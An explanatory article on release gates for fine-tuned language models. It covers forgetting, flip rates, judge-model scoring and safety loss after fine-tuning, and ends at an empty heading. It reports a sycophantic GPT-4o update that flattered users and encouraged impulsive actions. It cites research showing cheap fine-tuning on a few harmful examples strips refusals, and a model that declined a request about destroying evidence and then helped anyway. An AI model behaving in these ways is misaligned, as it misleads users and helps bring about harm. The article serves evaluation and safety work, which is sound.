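# Release gates for fine-tuned language models and the validity of scores given by judge models

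## What a release gate decides, and where judge models come in

A release gate is a rule for deciding whether a new version of a language model may replace the one already in use. Companies that build a product on a language model usually train it further on their own material so that it does their particular job better, but this training tends to cause unwanted changes too. A gate therefore compares the old and new versions on several properties, and blocks the release if any protected property gets worse by more than an agreed amount. Some properties are easy to measure. For those that are not, such as helpfulness or tone, many teams use a second language model, called the judge, to do the scoring. The judge's mistakes can hide a real loss or show one that didn't happen, and so lead to the wrong release decision however carefully the team wrote the rule.

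A company with a general-purpose assistant might train it on a few thousand old support conversations so that it can handle customer support. The company wants the new version to deal better with problems such as late parcels and disputed refunds, without any real loss in reasoning, safety or plain style. For example, the assistant should still calculate a part-month bill correctly, refuse to help a caller get into somebody else's account, and write without bursts of exclamation marks.

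### Fine-tuning and the base model

This extra training is called fine-tuning, which OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) defines as continuing to train a model on a smaller, domain-specific dataset to suit it to a specific task. The two motives are better results and lower running costs. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes how Intercom, a customer-service software company, replaced OpenAI's GPT with a much smaller fine-tuned model for a single summarisation task.

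The data a team supplies depends on the fine-tuning method. For supervised fine-tuning, the team collects prompts and the answers it wants, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) until its answers resemble those. For preference-based fine-tuning, the team supplies two answers to each prompt and marks the better one. One such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has a setting called beta that controls how closely the model sticks to its earlier behaviour. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a high value as conservative and a low one as aggressive. Reinforcement learning can work without ready-made answers. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Teams can also run methods in sequence, such as supervised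 fine-tuning followed by DPO.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the resources needed for this training. IBM's *Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine tuning* explains that the original weights stay frozen while training changes a small set of added parameters, called the adapter, which the system adds to the original weights when the model runs. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) describes the method as training only low-rank changes to selected matrices, the large tables of numbers that hold the weights. The change to a d × k matrix is the product of two thin matrices, one d × r and the other r × k, with r small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A team that keeps the adapter separate can remove it to restore the original model exactly.

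Fine-tuning can weaken a model's capabilities outside the target task even when it changes few weights. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters started with fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, and the models improved on its target tasks but got worse at other things.

The base model is the model before this round of fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model is the candidate for release. (Researchers also use "base model" for a model that has only learned to continue text and cannot yet follow instructions well. In a release decision, the base model can usually follow instructions already.) The base model is the natural comparison because users will have it if the team doesn't release the candidate.

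The alternative is a fixed pass mark. Under the scheme in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a new build goes live if every measure reaches its threshold. Engineers review the build by hand if a measure falls slightly short, and the gate blocks it if any measure falls far short, for example below 70% of the target. OpenAI has also applied pass marks to its customers' models. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail.

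A pass mark doesn't depend on the base model's score. Suppose the company sets the pass mark for reasoning at 80%. If fine-tuning lowers the score from 91% to 83%, the new version still passes, and every user gets a model that is eight points worse. A new version that raises the score from 74% to 78% fails, so users keep the weaker base model.

Comparing two models also makes some flaws in the test matter less. Test sets contain bad questions and wrong answer keys, and some graders are stricter than others. These flaws distort the difference between the models' scores only if they affect one model more than the other, which is a serious worry with judge models.

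Fixed floors are still useful. If the base model already helps one caller in ten get into a stranger's account, a new version that only matches it should not be released. A company can require both a minimum level of performance and no real loss from the base model.

A team that fine-tunes models will also increasingly have to write its own release rules. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, even active customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform from 6 January 2027. Much other fine-tuning starts from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the company's fine-tuning service has added more than 20 models since launch, from Qwen, DeepSeek and others. A team that trains a downloaded model on its own machines has only the checks it builds itself.

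### The gate, step by step

An axis is one property on which the team compares the two models, such as reasoning accuracy, harmful compliance or answer length. A regression is a loss on an axis relative to the base model. With those two words the procedure is short:

1. Choose the axes, the test prompts for each, the margins and the decision rule, and write them all down.
2. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts.
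3. Score both sets of answers with the same graders.
4. Compare the two sets of scores on each axis.
5. Apply the rule, and ship or block.

The margin in the first step is the largest loss the team agrees in advance to accept on an axis. The comparison in the fourth step has to show that the data rule out a larger loss.

Step one has to come first because a three-point margin on reasoning looks more reasonable once people have seen that support quality is up twelve points and reasoning is down three. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats preregistration as good practice for the same reason other research fields do, which is that evaluators settle the approach and objectives before they collect data. The guidance also calls for the same scoring criteria and graders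 for every model. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because an evaluator measuring the most a model can do may need to prompt each model differently. A release decision is about what customers will get, so both models should run the way the product will run them.

The test prompts must stay out of the training data, or the fine-tuned model may score well from memory. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning tells developers to set up their tests before training and to hold back part of the dataset for the comparison. For the support assistant, held-back conversations show whether the model got better at support. Checking whether it can still do algebra or refuse a dangerous request requires separate test sets, because support conversations contain almost nothing about either.

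A test run can crash, and a carelessly designed gate may then pass the model because there is no score to show a regression. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a gate for a small model with four billion parameters, prevents this by counting an unmeasured check as failed. The gate also requires that accuracy not drop by more than 0.05 on the test set of any earlier release, not just the previous one. Without a check like this, small losses can accumulate. For example, five releases that each lose two points, all within the margin, add up to a ten-point loss.

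### Two ways to be wrong

A release gate can pass a model that is worse than the one it replaces or block a model that is sound, and the two errors harm different people.

When a regression ships, it harms users first. A customer gets a wrong bill, or a stranger gets into her account, and she never agreed to try out a new model. The company then has to handle complaints, repair the damage and hurriedly return to the old version. When the gate blocks a sound model, the team that trained it loses weeks of work and the cost of the training run, and customers unknowingly go on getting poorer support. The team feels a wrongful block immediately but may hear about a shipped regression much later, if at all, which is another good reason to set the rule before anyone has a result to defend.

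OpenAI made the first error in public. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, as one might expect when a model flatters its users. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Three days later it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

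OpenAI's pre-deployment tests did not track sycophancy, so no sycophancy result could have stopped the launch. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics are good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. This is slightly at odds with fixing the rule in advance, though a team can write a testers' veto into the rule beforehand.

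How cautious a gate should be depends on the harm each kind of error does. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, notes that an unnecessary manual review uses up consultants' time, while a missed regression causes a production incident. Its default settings are less cautious than that comparison suggests. The gate estimates the probability that the new version is worse by a meaningful amount (three percentage points by default). It blocks the release if that probability reaches 80%, sends the case to a person if it reaches 50%, and otherwise promotes the new version. A candidate with a 45% chance of a meaningful regression would therefore be released without review, which might be tolerable if the gate were checking answer length but would be reckless for account security.

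### Which scores need a judge

A short program can compute many scores. It can compare a numerical answer to a reasoning question with the answer key, run unit tests (small programs that run code and check its output), or count the words in an answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such code-based graders as fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug. But they are brittle. If the key is "42.50" and the newly cheerful support model writes "That comes to forty-two fifty!", an exact-match check marks the answer wrong, and the company mistakes a change in tone for a loss of reasoning ability.

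Other qualities have no answer key. A helpful reply to an angry customer can take many forms. Safety is often hard to check automatically too, because a model can refuse without using any of the usual phrases, or apologise at length and then give the instructions anyway, and a keyword search gets both cases wrong. People can grade the answers, and Anthropic calls this the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive. Testing two models on three such qualities, with 500 prompts per quality, produces 3,000 answers. At two minutes each, grading them takes 100 hours for every candidate.

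Teams give this work to a judge, a language model that scores or ranks other models' answers. The International Network's guidance suggests using judges with detailed scoring instructions for items that no program can verify, and recommends that evaluators check the verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine scores easily instead of what they wanted to know.

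One conversation can need both kinds of scoring. Anthropic sketches a test in which an assistant handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit and left the ticket marked as resolved. A judge decides whether it showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. For the support assistant, the axes might divide up like this:

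| Axis | A typical test prompt | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Support quality | A customer disputes a refund | Judge, plus a check of the refund record |
| Reasoning | A part-month bill with one right total | Comparison with the answer key |
| Safety | A caller wants to get into someone else's account | Usually a judge |
| Plain style | An everyday question with no connection to support | Word count, plus a judge for tone |

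In pointwise scoring the judge grades one answer at a time, usually against a written scale. In pairwise scoring it receives both models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide contains a pointwise example very similar to the support assistant. A fictional company, Good Vibes Corp, wants energetic, super-friendly support replies, and a judge scores them for this from 0 to 4. The base model averages 2.525, and the fine-tuned model averages 0.45 more. A correct, businesslike reply with minimal warmth scores 1, while a single emoji or exclamation mark in a warm reply can be enough for a 3. The guide shows one pair of replies to a customer who asks about upgrading to faster delivery. The base model says it depends on the store's policies. The fine-tuned model says there is a good chance and offers to check the order's status, although nothing in the demonstration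 connects it to an order system. The scale covers only tone, so the judge has no reason to mark this offer down, and the guide includes no other measure.

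## How fine-tuning changes capability and style

Training a support assistant on refund conversations can make it worse at algebra or at answering in French. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. In recent experiments, the average drop in performance outside the target task ranges from zero to almost 40 percentage points, and much of the difference comes from ordinary training settings. Fine-tuning also changes style, partly by design and partly as a side effect.

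### Why training on one task affects others

A language model uses the same weights to produce a refund reply, a translation and a line of code, so a change that improves one can damage the others. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looked for this damage inside Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, after training on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model the new task faster than reinforcement learning did, but it disrupted more of the base model's circuits, which are groups of internal components that carry out a task together.

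Fine-tuning can introduce errors even when every training example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a very simple classifier that learns the right class for each input and also a preferred way of expressing it. Learning the preferred expression can shift the boundary between classes, which makes some previously correct answers wrong. Real language models are far more complicated, so this proves only that the effect can happen.

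Another way to describe the damage is as drift. A model gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and fine-tuning moves these probabilities away from the base model's. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x it is:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the base model, π is the fine-tuned model, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is 0 when the models are identical. If the base model opens half its replies with "Hello" and half with "Sorry", and the fine-tuned model opens 90% with "Hello" and 10% with "Sorry", the divergence for that choice is about 0.51.

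In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting elsewhere. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In language models, the figure was 71%. They also worked out which correct labels would give the small network the lowest KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends more on KL divergence than on the training method.

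Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the base model because it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy training). Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text that somebody else wrote, which may be nothing like what the base model would have produced. But Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) report in *Retaining by Doing* that the KL rule did not always hold in their experiments, so a low divergence on support prompts can't replace tests of other skills.

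Overfitting to an answer format is easier to spot. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. When a user types "Hello, world!", one of these models replies with a carbohydrate value. The base models recognised 98.8% of non-food messages as unrelated to food, and the fine-tuned models recognised 22.6%. With meal descriptions in other languages, the base models replied in the right language 77.3% of the time and the fine-tuned models 1.9%, even though the fine-tuned models' nutrient estimates were better. A support assistant could similarly ask for an order number when someone wants help with a poem.

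Format problems also make a lower score harder to interpret. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found code-trained models that put their answers inside Python code, or replied with a number when the test required a letter. These models may still have the knowledge being tested. That doesn't help a customer who can't find the answer, but it helps the team decide what to repair.

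### How much models forget

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on the others, along with mathematics and two safety test sets. They used correct answers from a larger Llama model for supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO, a common method, for reinforcement learning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. The table shows changes in percentage points, and "elsewhere" is the average over the tasks the model did not train on.

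| Model | Trained on | Supervised: target | Supervised: elsewhere | GRPO: target | GRPO: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
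| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that supervised fine-tuning did so badly in these results mostly because of the settings used. They reran the worst case, Llama on MMLU, with a lower learning rate (so that each training step changed the weights less) and fewer examples per step. Supervised fine-tuning then matched GRPO's score on MMLU and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, on a variant of supervised fine-tuning, and found that the model forgot less but also learned less.

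In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The settings with the highest tool-use score beat a gentler run by only 1.03 points, but left the model 9.27 points worse on a set of earlier abilities. A team that picks its candidate by support quality alone could easily accept this loss without noticing. On US bar exam questions, even the best compromise for supervised fine-tuning lowered the score on earlier abilities by 9.9 points. An on-policy alternative lowered it by 5.4 points and also learned more.

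A lower learning rate sometimes reduces the loss of existing abilities and sometimes makes it worse. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model's instruction-following score fell from 73.9% to 54.4% at a high rate but only to 68.9% at a lower one, with similar results in competition mathematics. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports the reverse for Qwen3-14B-Base. After one pass through the data, its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. Another option is to mix pretraining data into the new training data, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports greatly reduces forgetting even at high learning rates.

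Surveys of published models differ on how severe forgetting usually is. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Light training on small datasets did little harm, which is mildly reassuring for a company with a few thousand support conversations. However, some models trained on narrow coding data forgot a lot. Tang and colleagues compared 19 pairs, mostly popular mathematics and coding models, and found an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities.

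Differences between the tests probably explain part of this gap. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while Tang and colleagues included instruction following and conversation. Joshi and colleagues found most of the loss on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, mathematics or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A support assistant has to write its answers, so a release gate that relied on multiple-choice tests would miss much of the damage.

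### Damage that an average hides

Suppose the base model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The fine-tuned model also gets 800 right, but it has lost 70 of the old ones and gained 70 new ones. The average hasn't moved, yet 70 questions that used to work no longer do. Each of these is a negative flip, an item that the base model got right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is:

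NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[base model right on item i, fine-tuned model wrong on item i]

N is the number of items, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In the example, the rate is 70/1,000, or 7%. A positive flip is an item that the old model got wrong and the new model gets right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. This subtraction lets each gain cancel a loss, even though better parcel tracking for one customer does not help another who now gets the wrong refund.

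*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the measure for upgrades to image classifiers. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied it to language tasks out of concern for backward compatibility (whether a new version still works where people relied on the old one). It found flips after even slight changes in training. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) added a second number, the flip rate divided by the new model's error rate. In the example, this is 7% divided by 20%, so 35% of the fine-tuned model's errors are ones the base model didn't make. Apple's *MUSCLE* (2024) found flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips when the overall gain was small.

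More recent work confirms that a small change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but Llama 3.1 got 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly wrong. The paper reports a flip rate of 29.1% because it divides by the questions that Llama 3 got right. Dividing by all 3,000 questions, as in the formula above, gives 9.2%, so published flip rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. The paper studied full version updates from the model's developer, and a light fine-tune may cause fewer flips.

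Some flips are just luck. Two models that guess at random on yes/no questions will produce a negative flip 25% of the time. For multiple-choice tests with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the flips due to chance as:

F_chance = [(1 − a_base) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_tuned)

The two a's are the models' accuracies. The first factor estimates how often the base model guessed correctly, and the second is how often the fine-tuned model is wrong. If both models score 70% on four-option questions, chance alone should flip 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of items from right to wrong. The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to guess any option, which may not be true of real models.

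Repeated sampling is a more direct check. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version of two models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and counted a change only if it was too large for ordinary variation between runs. From Llama 3 to 3.1, this required a shift of at least two answers in ten. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but the model got reliably better at 321 questions and reliably worse at 270. Asking each question only once missed 179 of 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it found were within the noise.

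Cacioli's results also varied by subject. Llama 3.1 was better overall but worse at physics, and Qwen 3 was better overall than Qwen 2.5 but worse at law. The Qwen result is less convincing, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many declines as the real comparison. Still, a team should read its negative flips and look for a pattern, because 70 unrelated errors need a different fix from 70 errors about refunds in euros.

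### Style: what to count and what to judge

A short program can count several features of style on the same prompts for both models:

- **Length:** words per answer, including how long the longest answers get.
- **Lists:** the share of answers with bullet points or numbered steps.
- **Refusal phrases:** the share of answers with wording such as "I can't help with that".
- **Reading level:** for example the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which is 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59. Fifteen words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word give a grade of about 8, roughly the reading level of a 13-year-old.

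For the support assistant, exclamation marks per 100 words are also worth counting. None of these counts is good or bad in itself, so the team has to decide beforehand whether a rise or a fall in each would be worse. Shorter answers might be what the team wanted. A drop in refusal phrases could mean that the model now helps with dangerous requests, or that its answers to them have become incoherent. Length is worth counting separately, partly because judge models often favour longer answers.

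A person or a judge model has to assess tone. Hedging can be partly measured by counting words such as "may" and "perhaps", but whether the doubt is justified depends on the facts. For example, "Your refund should arrive by Friday" is reasonable if the bank controls the timing but evasive if the company has already cancelled the payment.

Sycophancy, the flaw that forced OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, also needs judgement. It is a tendency to please the user by agreeing with them, or by approving of what they did, when the facts don't support it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three measures of it at different stages of training. One is how often a model repeats the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. Another is social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image too much. The third tests whether a model abandons a correct answer under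 pressure:

1. The model answers a question, and a judge model (here GPT-5.4 mini) marks the answer.
2. The user objects to the answer.
3. The model replies, and the judge marks the new answer.

A model shows regressive sycophancy when it changes a right answer to a wrong one under pressure. When a release gate tests for this, it makes sense to compare the two models only on questions that both got right at first. Otherwise the fine-tuned model may face pressure on a different set of questions, perhaps easier ones. The team should also check that the model still accepts valid corrections, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

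Social sycophancy is closer to what happens in customer support. The ELEPHANT benchmark tests for it partly with posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One of its test sets contains only posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong, so a model that clears the writer counts as sycophantic (*SyPS*, 2026). In related work on personal advice, Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical (summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026).

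Fine-tuning a model to sound friendlier can make it less reliable and more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found both effects in models trained on replies that another model had rewritten to sound warmer, even though the rewriting instructions said to keep every fact, avoid emojis and add very little length. A company that wants cheerful support replies should therefore test whether its assistant still tells customers when a late fee was correct.

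### Choosing the test sets

For the support assistant, four groups of prompts cover most of these problems:

| Test set | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | Held-back conversations about parcels and refunds | Whether the training worked |
| Adjacent tasks | A sales enquiry, a complaint to summarise, a message unrelated to support | Support habits spreading to other requests |
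| General skills | Arithmetic, everyday knowledge, following instructions | Forgetting |
| Slices | Prompts in Polish, or from business customers | A loss for one group |

A slice is a part of the test set that the team scores separately. If 5% of the prompts are in Polish and accuracy on them falls by 40 points, the overall score falls by only two points. Each important slice needs enough prompts for a score of its own. The slices should come from the product's real users, because a public benchmark won't include the company's business accounts or the way its customers misspell product names.

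Some prompts should require both the new skill and an old one. Tang and colleagues tested mathematics models on problems with extra instructions, such as writing the whole answer in lower case. The share of correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the instruction-following score fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. A comparable support prompt would ask for a refund calculation in Polish, in no more than two sentences.

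Testing everything after every training run is expensive. Joshi and colleagues chose the same training settings with three of their nine tests of earlier abilities (MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful prompts) as with all nine. Using fewer tests is a good way to choose between candidates, but it doesn't show that the winner passes every test. In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) recommends a curated set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after each change. Small sets have limits, though. In Commey's own experiment, one model's success at extracting information fell from 100% to 90% after a change of prompt, but that was only two failures in 20 cases.

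Public benchmarks are useful for testing general skills, but many are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. A release gate can still catch a fall from 98% to 90% on such a test, but a damaged model may still answer easy questions correctly when it would fail harder ones. Questions that the base model always fails can't show a regression either. Llama 3 failed 906 of Cacioli's 2,000 questions on all ten attempts, which made almost half the test useless for this purpose. A team can run the base model several times first and choose questions that it usually gets right but that are hard enough to reveal less severe damage.

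Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is harder to detect. Besides inflating scores, it can make fine-tuning look more harmful than it is. If the base model memorised the answers, fine-tuning may disturb that memory, and the model will seem to have lost a skill. The best protection is to write new questions and keep them private. Changing the prices and dates in a billing problem is often enough, because the model then has to do the calculation.

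## How fine-tuning changes safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Researchers showed this in 2023, and it still happens, but newer results vary more. Some models lose safety and then recover it as training continues, and a few end up safer than they started. Safety scores can also be hard to interpret, because a model that has stopped making sense can get the same bad score as one that has become dangerous.

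### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers usually train chat models to refuse to do harmful things, such as write malware. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how well that training still works after a customer fine-tunes the model. They collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

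The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly increased harmfulness slightly less. In both models, harmfulness rose more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others.

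Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 250 of them mixed in, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original. Deliberately fine-tuning the same model on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Fine-tuned models still seem to detect harmful requests even when they stop refusing them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. In every one, a simple readout of the model's internal activity could still identify harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that turns this detection into a refusal. Intact detection helps anyone trying to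 repair a model, but it doesn't prevent harmful output, so a release gate has to test what the model writes.

The source of the training answers also affects safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, the model being fine-tuned. Training on these answers raised harm scores far less than training on the originals. This fits the earlier finding that training a model on its own answers causes less forgetting.

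### Safety over the course of training

Much of this research used training settings chosen without a practical reason. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out that a real team picks the settings that work best for its task, and that the models trained with those settings are the ones whose safety matters. They therefore trained models mostly on tasks with checkable answers and measured accuracy alongside safety.

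They used four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, and five datasets:

- **Alpaca:** general instructions, with no standard measure of accuracy.
- **GSM8K:** school mathematics problems with written solutions.
- **Science10k:** science questions with written reasoning.
- **ARC:** multiple-choice science questions, answered with a single letter.
- **BoolQ:** reading questions, answered "True" or "False".

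For each combination they tried four LoRA settings: two adapter sizes, each applied either to a few of the model's layers or to all the linear ones. They trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and tested after each one, which gave them 400 fine-tuned versions to compare. The safety test had 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, labelled each answer as harmful or not. For part of the analysis, a second evaluator, released with the SORRY-Bench test set, checked whether the answer complied with the request.

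Harm rates generally rose in the first and second epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started with a high harm rate, was safer, and only the smallest Llama model was worse on average. Accuracy was usually best in the last epoch, so a team choosing by accuracy would tend to pick one of the safer versions. But a team that stops early, perhaps to limit forgetting, could release the model at its least safe. The researchers don't know why safety recovers.

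The table gives Llama Guard's harm rate, in per cent, for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

The two Qwen models trained on ARC had learned to answer with one letter, and they kept doing so when the prompt was a harmful request. This helps explain their alarming safety results. When the researchers checked one ARC-trained version of Qwen 4B, most of its replies were single characters, and Llama Guard had marked many of them unsafe. A Llama 8B model trained on BoolQ had a similar problem. Asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked that unsafe. The base model's reply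 to the same request was also marked unsafe, but it did contain useful help, since the model declined and then offered cleaning tips anyway.

The two evaluators also gave different results for models trained on Alpaca, even though these models still wrote normal sentences. Compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates, because a model can respond to a risky request without saying anything dangerous. The smallest Llama model's harm rate fell between the first and fifth epochs, while its compliance rate rose.

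Changing the test set could also change whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model safer or more harmful. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B's harm rate was well below the base model's on the SORRY-Bench prompts, but above it on another set that contained only clearly malicious requests.

A team should run the whole gate again after a safety repair, because the repair can lower accuracy and may not reduce harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished adapter to preserve the original safety training. For Llama 1B trained on Science10k, the safest repaired version cut the harm rate from 10.8% to 6.0% but lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 46.3%. For Qwen 8B trained on the same data, even the safest repaired version was slightly more harmful than the unrepaired one and about ten percentage points less accurate.

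### Different runs, models and judges

Small changes in procedure can also affect a safety score. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training). They tested every version on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harm score for the Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral.

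The random seed could matter more. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama models trained in the same way on the same data, but with different seeds, complied with 73% and 82% of the harmful requests, a difference of about 40 prompts. Fine-tuning still raised the harm score in every combination of model and dataset tested.

Repeated answers from a single model varied too. When the prompt asked for a cruel message about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another. A release gate should use the product's temperature and collect several answers to each prompt. Measuring rare failures will take many more. Because the gate applies to one particular set of weights, it doesn't need to cover models trained with other seeds. But if the team retrains, even with the same recipe, the old safety result no longer applies.

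*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compares the original instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with derivatives that other people had fine-tuned and published. The comparison uses 15 public test sets, grouped into four scores. Three judge models labelled the answers by majority vote. The table shows the average change in points, with a plus sign for an improvement.

| Score | Llama derivatives (8) | Qwen derivatives (4) |
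|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Resisting requests for help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Accepting harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The Llama average oddly counts the version of Llama from before instruction training as a derivative. Without it, the cyberattack loss shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.6, and the loss on harmful requests from 4.9 to 3.1. The sample was also hand-picked and includes models that someone deliberately made unsafe. It shows how varied the damage can be, but it can't be used to estimate the damage from a typical fine-tune.

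All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the items. Han and Takahashi also tested their own safety patch, and its measured safety gain could become a loss when they scored the same answers with one judge instead of the majority. This is a concern for any team that relies on a single safety judge.

### Emergent misalignment

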